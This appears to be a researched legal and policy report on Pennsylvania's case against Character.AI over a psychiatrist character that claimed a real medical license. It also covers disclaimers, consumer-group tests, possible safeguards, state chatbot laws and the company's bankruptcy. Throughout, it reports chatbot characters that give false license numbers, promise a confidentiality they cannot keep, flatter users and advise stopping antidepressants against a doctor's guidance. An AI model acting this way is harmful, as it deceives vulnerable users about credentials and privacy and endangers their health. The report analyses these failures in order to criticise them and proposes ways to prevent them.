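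A ban on doctor characters would probably be unconstitutional. It would remove a lot of fiction to prevent a false claim that many of those characters never make. "Doctor" is often just a role, and the First Amendment protects the user who wants to argue with Dr. Watson about a murder. An order against license claims would address the problem more directly. The state could argue that a broad rule is simpler to enforce and that users cannot know which doctor character will claim a license next, but convenience is a poor reason to suppress lawful speech, especially when a narrower order is available.

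The state's legal theory favors this weakest option, because if a court agreed that the title alone is a violation, whichever character uses it, the natural remedy would be to remove the title everywhere. The narrowest order would be enough if the court relied on the false license number instead. Pennsylvania could still pursue characters that invite users to bring real symptoms, but it would need more than the title to identify them.

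Pennsylvania's courts have reason to be careful about an order that restricts future speech. In *Willing v. Mazzocone* (1978), the state's Supreme Court overturned an injunction against Helen Willing, who had walked outside Philadelphia's courts wearing a sign that accused her former lawyers of stealing from her. The trial court had found the accusation baseless, but the Supreme Court held that the injunction violated her right to speak under the Pennsylvania constitution. Character.AI could argue that an order covering millions of characters would restrict far more speech than the injunction against Willing did.

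Willing's case was about two lawyers' reputations, whereas the Medical Practice Act expressly authorizes injunctions to protect the public from unlicensed practice. Still, if an order merely repeated the statute, the company would not know which characters could put it in contempt of court, and the safe response would be to delete every doctor character on the site. A judge could reduce that risk by prohibiting characters from claiming a current medical license in a real jurisdiction when a user asks about their actual qualifications.

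## Do disclaimers change what users believe?

Nobody appears to have measured whether Character.AI's disclaimers change what users of its doctor characters believe. The closest evidence comes from consumer groups whose staff posed as users and found that characters contradicted the on-screen notices, in some cases during conversations of more than 100 messages. These findings weaken the company's claim that it told users the characters were fictional. But the testers knew they were chatting with software, so their results cannot show how many ordinary users took a character for a licensed professional.

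Pennsylvania did not bring a consumer deception claim, so it may never have to prove what anyone believed. Belief could still matter because a court might read Emilie's words as a reasonable user would, and because the First Amendment may require the state to show that a disclaimer is not enough. Similar questions have come up in consumer protection law for decades, mostly in advertising cases.

### The net impression test

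The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) judges a message by its net impression, meaning what a reasonable consumer takes from the whole message, disclaimers included. In a policy statement on deception, the FTC (1983) set three conditions for calling a practice deceptive:

1. It is likely to mislead consumers.
2. Those consumers are acting reasonably in the circumstances.
3. The misleading point is "material," meaning that it is likely to affect what they choose or do.

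The FTC does not have to find that a practice actually misled anyone. When a business makes a claim outright, the agency determines its meaning from the words themselves and generally does not need a consumer survey.

Parts of the FTC's policy help Character.AI. The FTC looks at "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately," so a regulator could not quote Emilie's claim to a license and ignore the notice below it. A business is also not liable for every foolish misreading. The name "Danish pastry" is not deceptive just because a few people may believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark.

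But the policy also states that "pro forma statements or disclaimers may not cure otherwise deceptive messages." If reasonable consumers could understand a message in two ways and one of them is false, the business is liable for the false one. To win a deception case, Character.AI would therefore have to show that only an insignificant number of users took the license claim seriously, or that they were unreasonable to do so. Showing that most users read its chats as fiction would not be enough.

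FTC staff later applied these principles to websites and apps in *How to Make Effective Disclosures in Digital Advertising* (2013). Under this guidance, a disclosure can limit a claim that would otherwise mislead, but it "cannot cure a false claim." If the disclosure contradicts a material claim, the business has to change the claim.

### Comparing the notice with Emilie's reply

Every chat included a notice that users should treat everything a character said as fiction, but the character Emilie replied to the investigator, "I actually am licensed in PA."

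A qualification leaves part of the original claim true. If a hotel advertises free breakfast and adds "weekdays only," guests still get free breakfast on Tuesday. The notice negates Emilie's entire claim to be licensed, because a character whose every statement is fiction has no license. Under the FTC staff's approach, that is a contradiction, and the company would have to stop the reply because a larger or brighter notice would not fix it.

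Character.AI's best answer is that the notice does not conflict with the reply, because it tells users to read the reply as fiction. If reasonable users took the reply as a line in a story, there was no false claim for the notice to correct. The FTC guidance leaves room for this argument, since its "ultimate test" is whether the information is "actually conveyed to consumers." That depends on how users understand the chat, which nobody can learn by measuring the notice.

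The notice follows some of the FTC staff's recommendations, since it stays on the screen, is close to the conversation, and doesn't require users to follow a link. It does worse on clarity, because it doesn't mention licenses. In the Federal Register (2016), the FTC wrote that qualifying information must be prominent and unambiguous enough "to overcome any misleading impression." The notice is also general and always present, while Emilie's reply was a specific answer to a question the user had just asked. Users may give her answer more weight, but that is a guess.

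The notice may be even less effective when users listen instead of reading, because they might not be looking at the screen when a character claims to be licensed. Character.AI offers audio versions of its characters' messages, and the FTC guidance recommends spoken disclosures for spoken claims. The investigator apparently chatted with Emilie in writing, so Pennsylvania's case does not raise this problem.

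Much also depends on which consumers a court considers. When a business aims a message at a particular group, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand it, and gives the example of terminally ill people offered a cure. The company would argue that its audience is adults looking for entertainment, particularly since it barred users under 18 from open-ended chats in late November 2025. The state would point to people who search for "psychiatry" and choose a character whose description calls the user "her patient." The depressed users among them have more reason than others to hope that the doctor is real.

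Materiality would be the easiest condition to meet. The FTC presumes that a claim is material if it is express or significantly involves health, and a license claim in a conversation about depression meets both criteria.

None of this binds a Pennsylvania court interpreting the Medical Practice Act. The 2013 guidance is staff advice about advertising, and Emilie's reply is not an advertisement in the ordinary sense, although the 1983 policy covers a company's whole "course of dealing" with a customer. The licensing theory is also simpler, because if the court accepts the Pennsylvania Department of State's view that the title and the false number are violations in themselves, the company could lose under the statute even if it proved that every user understood the notice.

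### What the testers found

In June 2025, the Consumer Federation of America reported on a test of Character.AI's most popular mental health character, "Therapist," which had more than 46 million recorded interactions. When the tester asked whether it was licensed, the character claimed to be a Licensed Clinical Professional Counselor and a Nationally Certified Counselor. When the tester then asked for its counselor's license number, the character refused, claiming that its profession's code of ethics prohibited sharing the number with anyone.

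That refusal could mislead users in a different way from Emilie's false number, which they could look up and discover to be a lie. If users believe that therapists are not allowed to reveal their numbers, they have nothing to check and may think it rude to ask again.

The character also told the tester that anything the user shared was confidential unless a court or other legal process required disclosure. But the company's privacy policy allowed it to use chats for purposes including marketing and training its models.

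The group objected that the notice about licensed professionals was in smaller type than the tagline "I'm a licensed CBT therapist" and was visible only during the first exchanges. The notice was also missing from the company's emails to bring users back. These criticisms are fair, but the complaint leaves out the general notice at the foot of the chat, which other testers found on screen throughout. The company's disclosures were therefore better than they appear in the complaint.

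The group found similar behavior on Meta's AI Studio, where users can also create characters. A therapist character there claimed to be licensed in Washington, D.C., New York and Maryland, all places where the tester had lived or used the device. It then claimed to be licensed in 33 other jurisdictions. Meta's only warning, that some messages might be "inaccurate or inappropriate," disappeared once the first few messages had filled the screen.

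Hengesbach and Winters published a longer test of Character.AI in January 2026 for the U.S. PIRG Education Fund and the Consumer Federation of America. One researcher opened a free account, searched for "therapy," "therapist" and "psychiatrist," and chose the four most-used general therapist characters and the most popular general psychiatrist. The researcher had one conversation of roughly 100 to 200 messages with each, playing an adult with anxiety and depression who was unhappy with a new antidepressant and with the psychiatrist who prescribed it.

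| Character | Interactions by January 14, 2026 | How its page described it |
|---|---|---|
| Therapist | 7.3 million | "a compassionate Therapist Character" |
| Psychiatrist | 4.8 million | "trained to diagnose and treat mental health conditions" |
| Therapy | 3.4 million | "your virtual therapist" |
| Therapy bot | 1.8 million | "an empathetic AI" |
| Therapist (called North) | 1.3 million | "a licensed therapist" |

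The "Therapist" character with 46 million interactions is missing from this list, though the researcher looked for the most-used characters. The company or the character's creator may have removed it after the 2025 complaint, but neither has confirmed this.

One of the five characters falsely claimed during the chat to be licensed. The published script contains no question about licenses, so this result can't be used to estimate how many characters would make that claim when asked. The researcher asked every character, "Are you going to share what I'm telling you?" All five promised confidentiality. One replied, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me."

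False promises of confidentiality are harder to excuse as fiction than a false license, because the license is part of the character's invented background, while the promises describe who will see the user's real chat. A user who believes them may type real secrets, which the company then receives. Hengesbach and Winters argue that the fiction notice and the promises together would be "at best confusing."

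Two of the characters gave the researcher plans for coming off the antidepressant. The most-used "Therapist" first recommended reducing the dose slowly under a doctor's guidance, but about 30 messages later it gave its own schedule. When the researcher mentioned that their psychiatrist thought the drug was helping, the character wrote, "Forget the professional advice for a moment." The psychiatrist character first warned that changes in medication need professional guidance, but about 90 messages later it offered to talk the researcher through stopping.

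The notice at the bottom of the screen stayed the same while the characters' advice got worse. Hengesbach and Winters quote it as including the sentence that told users not to rely on what a character said "as fact or advice." Hengesbach's shorter quotation in STAT had left unclear whether the company had dropped that sentence. That the full report includes it helps the company, because throughout the chat users could see a direct warning against relying on advice.

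The researcher was testing the characters, and a tester who pushes the conversation toward stopping medication will find more failures than a typical user would. The researcher had only one conversation with each character, so another attempt could have gone differently. The results show that these failures can happen with very popular characters, but not how often they do.

### What users may have understood

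The same test contains evidence that favors the company, which its critics do not discuss. Three of the five pages used the words "character," "virtual" or "AI," so users had a hint from the creator as well as the company's notice. The psychiatrist's replies also looked like fiction, with the character's speech in quotation marks and stage directions such as "They lean forward slightly, voice calm but firm with care." Few people would expect a real psychiatrist to write that way, and a regular user of the site would recognize it as role-play.

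But the psychiatrist character used the same style to ask when the user had last missed a day of Prozac. A user who knows that the chair, the notebook and the steady eye contact are imaginary can still answer truthfully about a real prescription.

Users may believe that a character is human, that it is a licensed professional, or only that its advice is good. A notice that the character is "not a real person" directly addresses the first belief. Someone who accepts the notice will probably also conclude that the character has no license, but may still trust its advice. The danger to patients comes largely from that trust, although Pennsylvania's case is mainly about the belief that a character is licensed.

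Some users seem to have thought a person was typing. The company's help pages include an entry for users who ask whether people are "spectating these chats" because a character spoke like "a real person behind the keyboard." The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) quotes the company's answer, that characters "are good at pretending to be real." The entry suggests that the confusion was common enough to need an answer, but the company also corrects it there.

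Kentucky's lawyers also quote Apple App Store reviews as evidence that users took characters for real people. The reviews date from August 2024, before the company introduced its current disclaimers, so they may show that the old one-line notice failed with some users, but not whether the current disclaimers work. Lawyers suing the company also chose which reviews to include, and people who write reviews are not a random sample of users.

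Surveys provide clearer evidence of how people use chatbots than of what they believe about them. The Kentucky Attorney General cites a Common Sense Media study in which 12% of teenagers said they used AI companions for emotional or mental health support. Hengesbach and Winters cite a finding by the UK government's AI Security Institute that a third of people in the UK had used AI for emotional support, most often through general-purpose chatbots. Neither survey was about doctor characters on Character.AI.

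These figures both help and hurt Character.AI's defense. People who knowingly turn to AI for support are not deceived about what it is, and some seem to benefit. Hengesbach and Winters describe one study in which users of a specially designed therapy chatbot reported less anxiety and depression. But Character.AI's notice also tells users to treat the answers as fiction, and people seeking support are not doing that. The company's defense depends on users accepting both parts of the notice, and many may accept only that the character is not a real person.

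Research on flattery helps explain why trust can survive a warning. Chatbots often agree with users too readily, and according to studies cited by Hengesbach and Winters, people may prefer those replies to truthful ones and rate them as more trustworthy. All five characters in their test flattered the researcher. In another study they cite, participants who trusted a chatbot highly or saw it as a friend were also more emotionally dependent on it. This is a correlation, so the dependence may have caused the trust or the reverse. Neither finding measures the effect of a disclaimer.

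The Kentucky Attorney General quotes a health advisory from the American Psychological Association, which warns that adolescents are less likely than adults to question what a bot tells them. The warning could matter a great deal to Kentucky's complaint, which is largely about children. It is less useful for judging Emilie's chat in 2026, after the company had restricted minors' access.

A fairly simple experiment could test the company's defense by randomly assigning adults to chat with the same doctor character with no notice, the general notice about fiction, or a notice that also denies any license. The character would claim a license in every group. Afterward, participants would say whether they believed the claim and whether they would follow the character's advice. If the general notice reduced belief in the license almost to zero, the company would have strong evidence that it had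 told users what they needed to know. If many participants still believed the claim, the state could show why a disclaimer is not enough.

The company could also learn from its own records how often users ask doctor characters about their licenses and what they write next. Interaction counts cannot show whether disclaimers change what users believe, because they do not distinguish people playing a game from people seeking treatment.

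Hengesbach and Winters acknowledge this gap, calling it "an open question" whether the disclosures are enough when the characters contradict them. Their conclusion is more careful than that of the 2025 complaint, which called the warnings "woefully inconsistent, short-lived, and insufficient."

### Complaints about deception

In a letter to the FTC, the American Psychological Association was among the first to describe the problem as consumer deception. Its chief executive, Arthur Evans, wrote that chatbots posing as licensed psychologists seemed "to fit squarely within" the agency's mission to prevent deceptive practices. Futurism reported that a Character.AI spokesperson responded by pointing to the disclaimer at the foot of each chat. The company later used the same defense in Pennsylvania.

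The Consumer Federation of America and 21 other groups made the argument to the FTC and state regulators in their June 2025 complaint. One of the groups was Bucks County Consumer Protection, so a local Pennsylvania agency had raised the issue almost 11 months before the state sued.

In their complaint, the groups ask officials to investigate false claims about licenses and confidentiality, inadequate warnings, and the companies' failure to follow their own terms. Character.AI's terms ban medical advice, and the groups argue that failing to enforce the ban is deceptive in itself, regardless of the notice in the chat. The argument is reasonable, though a company can enforce a rule badly without having made users a false promise.

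The company's emails promoting therapist characters may be the strongest part of a deception case, because the company sent them itself and they are much closer to ordinary advertising than a character's reply is. The FTC says that a deceptive first contact can break the law even if the customer learns the truth later, so a notice inside the chat might come too late for someone drawn in by an email. That would depend on what each email claimed, since a subject line such as "Therapy bot sent you a message" does include the word "bot."

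States other than Texas have also scrutinized chatbot companies. In December 2025, a bipartisan group of 42 attorneys general wrote to more than a dozen technology companies urging stronger safeguards against flattering and delusional output, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). Such output is a broader problem than false credentials.

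Kentucky sued Character Technologies and its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, a month later, on January 8, 2026. Bloomberg Government described the suit as the first chatbot harm case brought by a state. According to Legal Reader, Kentucky is suing under its consumer protection and data protection acts, among other laws, and is seeking at least $2,000 for each violation.

Doctor characters are a small part of that case. The Kentucky Attorney General alleges that chatbots calling themselves "psychologists," "therapists" and "doctors" gave minors mental health advice "without any professional degree." In that allegation, the state's lawyers do not describe a particular doctor character or quote a false license number. Pennsylvania's single conversation with Emilie is better evidence on this point.

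Kentucky addresses the disclaimers more directly than Pennsylvania does. The Kentucky Attorney General acknowledges that the company added notices that its chatbots are not real, but argues that the chatbots "may contradict, and therefore negate," those notices by claiming to be genuine. This follows the FTC staff's view that a disclosure cannot fix a claim it contradicts. But contradicting a notice does not necessarily negate it, because a user may still believe the notice. The contradiction helps Kentucky's case only if the user believes the character or is unsure which to trust.

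In the response Legal Reader quoted, the company said it was reviewing the allegations and emphasized its restrictions on users under 18. It did not mention disclaimers. Emphasizing age restrictions was a sensible response to a suit about children, but those restrictions don't protect an adult who asks a character whether it is licensed.

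## What could a platform do besides posting a disclaimer?

A platform could stop most false license claims without deleting its fictional doctors. The most promising approach is to check replies for such claims before users see them, and to answer questions about credentials out of character. Character.AI's best-known changes protect minors, but Pennsylvania's investigator was an adult. Some newer state laws require little more than the notice Character.AI already displays, while others prohibit chatbots from claiming a license or providing therapy.

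### How competing chatbots answered

Spotlight PA's test in June 2026 suggests that whether a chatbot falsely claims to be licensed depends heavily on how the company builds it. White reports that the newsroom searched online articles and message boards for 10 popular companion and role-playing chatbots. A reporter picked a ready-made doctor character or, where necessary, wrote a description to create one. The reporter then gave the chatbots hypothetical symptoms and asked them for a diagnosis and about their credentials.

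Chatbots on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI gave false Pennsylvania license numbers. Some first replied that they needed more information to make a diagnosis. Talkie's "Dr. Jenna," which had more than 37,000 "connectors," suggested depression, asked about family history and claimed five years of practice.

White does not give separate results for the rest of the 10 or make clear whether they included ChatGPT, Claude and Google Gemini, none of which claimed to have a license. The test therefore does not provide a failure rate for companion sites.

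Some of the five failures are more serious than others. Replika and Nomi.AI require users to create their own characters, so users who make a character a doctor know where the title came from, unlike those who find Dr. Jenna or Emilie ready-made.

Replika told White that it "is not a medical triage service and has never offered itself as one." It also said it had "taken measures" to address "valid concerns" raised by Pennsylvania's lawsuit, but did not describe the measures. Kindroid pointed to its terms of service, which describe its products as entertainment, and declined to comment on possible legal action. The other three companies did not answer questions about safeguards.

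Meta's AI Studio had the same problem in 2025. A therapist character there told a reporter for 404 Media that its license number was LP94372 and offered to explain how to verify it. The reporter got similar answers from other users' characters and from some the reporter had built.

### Where each measure would have changed Emilie's chat

The Pennsylvania Department of State describes the investigator's session in enough detail to show where five possible measures would have taken effect.

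| Measure | First effect on the session | What could still have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Screening new characters | Before the session, when Emilie's creator entered "Doctor of psychiatry" | A reworded version of Emilie could have appeared |
| Filtering searches | When the investigator searched for "psychiatry" | He could have found Emilie another way |
| A standing instruction against claiming real licenses | When Emilie claimed to be registered in the United Kingdom | Emilie could still have offered an assessment |
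| Checking replies | At the same claim, before he saw it | Emilie could still have offered an assessment |
| Dropping the role | When he asked about a Pennsylvania license | Emilie could still have offered an assessment and claimed UK registration |

Tests by journalists and consumer groups offer some evidence about these measures, although none of them compared one measure with another.

### Screening characters and searches

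Character.AI already seems to scan characters for professional titles, since it adds an extra warning to some characters. It could use the same scan to hold a character for review or refuse to publish it. But the scan may be too crude for bans, even if it works well enough for warnings. Users have reportedly seen the warning on Thanos and Mr. Darcy, where it is unnecessary but does little harm. Banning characters on the same basis would remove both of them.

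The company could instead block only descriptions that claim a license. That would catch the "Therapist" character's tagline, "I'm a licensed CBT therapist," and block very little fiction. It would miss Emilie, whose description gives a title but doesn't claim a license. It would also have missed the Consumer Federation of America's test character, which claimed a license even though its creator had described it as unlicensed. Screening covers only what creators write, and the model can add a false claim later.

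Creators can also reword a title, such as by changing "doctor of psychiatry" to "healer of troubled minds," which a list of banned words would miss. An AI system that evaluated the meaning of the description might catch the change, but it would then have to distinguish a character presented as a therapist from a fantasy character such as a wizard.

A ban on medical titles would also hurt some clinical training, because it would block characters who play a supervising physician or demonstrate a psychiatric interview. Students could still practice interviewing a simulated patient, since that character doesn't need a title. The company could exempt medical schools, but it would have to verify who was asking.

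Filtering searches is less drastic than removing characters. When someone searches for "psychiatry," the platform could show information about finding a licensed professional and leave out doctor characters, which users could still open by name or through a link. People who search for "psychiatry" are probably more likely to want help than people who search for "Doctor Strange," although a novelist might search for either.

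The filter would not affect people who search for "someone to talk to," and it would not affect the company's promotional emails, which have recommended therapist characters.

### Controlling what the model writes

The company could add a standing instruction to every prompt, alongside the creator's description and the conversation, telling the model never to claim that a character holds a current license from a real authority. It would need to cover more than American licenses, because Emilie claimed to be registered with the UK's General Medical Council before the investigator asked about Pennsylvania.

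This measure is cheap, but models do not always follow instructions, as the Consumer Federation of America's character showed. The company's own instruction might work better, because the company can train its model to prioritize it over anything a creator or user writes. That priority matters because a user's request can otherwise override a chatbot's caution. Replika's chatbot was cautious at first, but stopped being so once the reporter assigned it a doctor's role.

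Long chats are another risk. In the consumer groups' 2026 test, some characters became less cautious about medication as the conversation went on, and an instruction about licenses might weaken in the same way.

The company could also check the model's replies with a classifier, an AI system that sorts text into categories. If the classifier flagged a reply for claiming a professional license, the site would withhold it and have the model write another. This would work even when the model failed to follow its instructions, though it would add some cost and delay to each message.

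The classifier would have to recognize when a character claims a license, because searching for license numbers by format would not be enough. A filter for the "MD" prefix on Pennsylvania doctors' licenses would have missed the numbers that Emilie, Dr. Jenna and Meta's character gave, and a filter for any long number would also block phone numbers. The classifier would not have to look up the license, because no chatbot holds a Pennsylvania health care license.

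Even an accurate classifier could block a lot of harmless fiction if license claims are rare. To use invented figures, suppose one reply in 10,000 contains a license claim, and the classifier catches 99% of those claims and wrongly flags 0.1% of other replies. In a million replies, it would catch 99 claims and block about 1,000 replies that contained none.

The company could reduce those errors by running the classifier only after a user asks about credentials. If one in 10 of those replies contained a license claim, the same classifier would catch 99,000 claims per million replies checked and wrongly block 900 replies that contained none. But it would miss claims a character made without being asked.

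### Answering a sincere question

A character could also drop its role when a user sincerely asks about its credentials. In Emilie's chat, the clearest moment to do so was the question about Pennsylvania. The company could have stepped in earlier, when the investigator asked whether Emilie could assess whether medication might help, because a real patient could act on the answer.

It is hard to tell from the text alone whether a user is sincere. Mentioning a real drug or a real place, or using the word "seriously", can suggest sincerity, but people also do all of these things when writing stories.

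The site could answer questions about credentials outside the story, so it wouldn't have to guess whether a user is role-playing. When a user asks about a license, a separate box could state that the character is an AI and has no license, and the scene could then continue. This would delay a playful user by a few seconds but give a worried one a true answer when they ask. The site would still have to block the character from falsely claiming a license, or the character would contradict the box, as Emilie contradicted the disclaimer.

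Role-players often use brackets for remarks outside the story. The company could guarantee a truthful answer to any bracketed question, which would disrupt the fiction less than interrupting every scene. But this would mostly help experienced users, who are probably the least likely to mistake a character for a doctor.

An out-of-character answer, combined with a check on replies, would remove Emilie's false credentials while keeping the fictional psychiatrist. These measures would also fit the narrowest order a court could issue, which is the easiest to defend under the First Amendment. They would not make medical advice safe, because a character can recommend stopping a drug without claiming a license.

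### What Character.AI has changed

Character.AI's biggest change was to bar users under 18 from open-ended chats in late November 2025. A news story reproduced by the AI Incident Database describes the restriction more broadly, as a ban on minors "interacting with or creating chatbots." The company had also announced a separate model for minors in 2024.

After settling families' lawsuits in January 2026, Character.AI said in a joint statement with the plaintiffs' law firm that it had taken "innovative and decisive steps with regard to AI safety and teens" (Michigan Public, 2026). Those steps may protect children, but they do nothing for an adult who searches for a psychiatrist.

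The company also says it tests its products for problems. A spokesperson quoted in *Pennsylvania sues AI chatbot as state lawmakers wrestle with stricter regulations* (Downard, 2026) referred to "robust internal reviews and red-teaming processes." Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. The spokesperson did not say whether testers ask doctor characters about their licenses, which would be an easy test to run. Four days after the state sued, a journalist found a "Medical professional" character that still claimed to be licensed.

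### Laws against implying a license

The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) distinguishes rules that require a chatbot to disclose that it is an AI from rules that prohibit it from impersonating a licensed professional. A disclaimer that a character is fictional does much more to satisfy the first kind of rule than the second.

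California has both kinds. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025), or AB 489, contains two prohibitions:

1. California already restricted the use of professional titles and other terms that falsely imply a health care license. Licensing boards can now enforce those restrictions against anyone who "develops or deploys" an AI system that uses such terms in its "advertising or functionality."
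2. An AI system may not use terms implying that a licensed "natural person" is providing its care, advice, reports or assessments.

Under California's law, each use of a prohibited term is a separate violation, and a licensing board can seek an injunction. The law expressly covers the company that deploys the system, and its term "functionality" is broad enough to include a character's replies. This avoids a problem in Pennsylvania's case, where the company can argue that it merely allowed Emilie to claim a license.

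AB 489 makes no exception for fiction or disclaimers. Character.AI's notice would help most against the second prohibition, because "not a real person" denies that a natural person is providing the care. It would help less against the first, where the company would have to argue that a license claim inside labeled fiction does not imply a license.

Another California law makes that argument harder to make. It generally requires clinics that use generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters to include a disclaimer and instructions for reaching a human, according to the official summary of AB 489. The legislature therefore knew how to make a disclaimer part of a rule, but did not do so in AB 489.

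The Medical Board of California supported the bill, and its *Legislative Analysis* (2025) lists plans to publicize the law and, if needed, create an enforcement code for it.

Tennessee's rule is narrower. According to *Tennessee Bans AI Mental Health Chatbots*, an article for small businesses, the state prohibits AI systems from representing themselves as qualified mental health professionals, with a penalty of $5,000 per violation. The law took effect on July 1, 2026. A fiction notice would face much the same difficulty there as in California, because the violation is the system's claim to be a professional.

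New York's pending S7263 would go further by barring chatbots from giving "any substantive response, information, or advice" that licensing laws reserve for professionals, according to Dechert. Character.AI could not comply by labeling such a response as fiction.

### Laws that require disclosure

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires operators of companion chatbots to provide a "clear and conspicuous" notice that the chatbot is "artificially generated and not human" if a reasonable person would be misled into believing it is human. Skadden's *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) notes that the law does not explain how to apply the reasonable person test.

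Character.AI's current notice probably meets this requirement because it begins, "This is A.I. and not a real person." The company's original line, "Everything Characters say is made up!", probably would not have, since a human can also make things up. The current notice's instruction to treat everything as fiction therefore adds little under SB 243.

SB 243 expressly preserves duties under other laws, so a company that complies with it can still violate those laws. Emilie's chat could have carried an adequate notice under SB 243 and still violated AB 489.

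California's SB 243 exempts video game characters, but only if they stick to the game and cannot discuss subjects such as mental health. A psychiatrist character who asks about a user's depression would not be exempt, even inside a game.

MultiState's *State AI Chatbot Regulation Tackles Disclosure and Safety in 2026* (2026) lists Utah, Colorado and Maine alongside California as states that have adopted disclosure rules. Quartz (2026) reports that Utah's law allows mental health chatbots to operate if they disclose that they are software and protect what users tell them. Character.AI's fiction notice might meet the first condition, but it doesn't protect users' private information.

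According to Downard, a bill in Congress would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbots to regularly tell all users that they are not human and have no professional credentials. Character.AI's general notice would not meet this disclosure requirement because it does not mention credentials. Its additional notice includes the required information but would have to reappear during the chat.

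Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law in October prohibiting a dozen kinds of "unsafe AI companion features" in chats with minors, effective January 1. A disclaimer does not make a prohibited feature lawful, but the law would not cover an adult's conversation with Emilie.

### Bans on AI therapy

*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont as of November 2026, but their laws are rather different. Tennessee's is closer to AB 489, because it restricts what an AI system can claim to be and does not ban chatbots.

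Illinois and Nevada acted first, in 2025. Companies in Illinois may not offer AI therapy or advertise chatbots as therapy tools unless a licensed professional is involved, according to the Daily Herald's *Illinois bans AI therapy as some states begin to scrutinize chatbots*. Newsday reports fines of up to $10,000 in Illinois and $15,000 in Nevada.

The other states followed in 2026. Maine's law, which took effect on July 29, treats offering AI therapy without a licensed professional as an unfair trade practice (Becker's Behavioral Health, *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026*, 2026). Colorado's took effect on August 12. Vermont prohibits companies from providing, advertising or offering mental health services unless a professional provides them or they are part of an approved study (Digital Health Insights, 2026). Rhode Island's law takes effect in January 2027.

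A fiction notice would not satisfy a ban on providing therapy if a character actually provided it, just as with the ban on practicing medicine. The notice could still help the company argue that a particular chat was only a story about therapy, at least when the user had invented the patient.

Advertising restrictions may be a bigger problem for Character.AI because it sent emails promoting therapist characters, though a regulator would still have to show that the emails advertised therapy rather than entertainment.

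The boundary is unclear even for companies that do not present their chatbots as fiction. An executive at Earkick, a mental health app, told Newsday that much about Illinois's law was still "very muddy," and the company had not restricted access there. A role-playing site would be harder to classify, because some users can treat a character as entertainment while others treat the same character as a therapist.

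### Pennsylvania's chatbot bills

Pennsylvania has not adopted any of these approaches for chatbots like Emilie. Its Senate passed Senate Bill 1090, the SAFECHAT Act, 49 to 1 in March 2026. City & State PA (2026) reports that the bill would require companion chatbots to disclose that they are not human and would add safeguards against suicide and self-harm. Operators would also have to repeat the disclosure at least every three hours to users they know are children, according to Broad + Liberty's *Pennsylvania Senate passes AI chatbot safety bill* (2026). The bill went to a House committee, which had not voted on it by June.

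The House passed its own measure, House Bill 2006, by 133 votes to 70 on September 28 and sent it to the Senate. A summary by the Pennsylvania House Democrats lists age checks, parental consent, protocols for suicidal or violent users, and disclosure that the user is not talking to a human. Fines could reach $100,000 per day for each violation.

Republican Representative Jason Ortitay objected that companies would have to "collect more information on everyone" to identify children, according to the Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *House passes kids' chatbot safety bill but gets pushback on invasiveness* (2026). NetChoice (2026), a technology industry group, made the same objection and called the bill's requirements vague.

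Both chatbot bills have probably died, as there is no public sign that either became law. As the session wound down in October, KYW Newsradio's *Here's what Pa. bills have and haven't been signed into law* (2026) reported that each chamber had only two days scheduled after the election and that little was likely to pass. The Express' *As Pennsylvania's legislature wraps up its session, many bipartisan bills are poised* (2026) explains that bills that fail have to start again next year.

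Downard reports that two other proposals cleared a House committee in May. House Bill 1925 would require health care providers and insurers to disclose their use of AI, and House Bill 95 would require disclosure of AI-generated content. Neither appears to address a character that claims a medical license. Even if all four bills had passed, Character.AI's existing notice would have covered much of what the company had to tell adults, and the dispute over Emilie would still have depended on the Medical Practice Act.

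## Can the case still be decided after the company's bankruptcy?

A court could still decide Pennsylvania's case, but Character Technologies may run the platform only until about December 31, 2026. The bankruptcy probably does not stop the suit, because federal law lets states continue most cases that protect public health and safety. The planned sale of Character.AI is a bigger obstacle. After the sale closes, the company will no longer run any characters that a judge could restrict, and Pennsylvania would probably have to pursue the buyer instead.

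### The bankruptcy and the sale

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12 (case 26-11603). Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganizes or sells its business. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and said it would shut the platform down if it received no suitable bid. Its bankruptcy application also cited high costs and potential litigation liabilities, according to Bot Mutiny. The company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

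Disney was the "stalking horse" bidder for some of the assets, meaning it made the opening bid that others had to beat. The bankruptcy court approved rules for the sale on November 4, with bids due on November 24 and an auction on December 1, according to *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026).

The opening bid for the platform itself came from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company formed on November 13, one day before Character Technologies named it as a bidder. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that Judge Brendan Shannon made Character Technologies reveal who was backing the bidder. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

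*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (Character.AI Team, 2026) reports that Smirks and Pangs won the platform with a bid of more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. Disney won a separate $20 million deal that includes a license to some of the company's technology but not the consumer app, so Disney would not be running Emilie. If the Smirks and Pangs deal fails, the backup bidder, Immersive Holdings, can buy the platform.

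Neither sale is final. Shannon is due to consider them on December 7 and 8, and the company expects to close both around December 31. The company says Smirks and Pangs will keep the platform running and that existing users will keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. Emilie could therefore remain available after the sale, if the character is still on the site.

### Does the bankruptcy halt Pennsylvania's suit?

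When a company files for bankruptcy, section 362 of the US Bankruptcy Code stops most lawsuits against it, including those already under way. This automatic stay takes effect without a judge's order and keeps creditors from racing to seize the company's remaining assets. Unless an exception applies, Pennsylvania's suit has been on hold since October 12.

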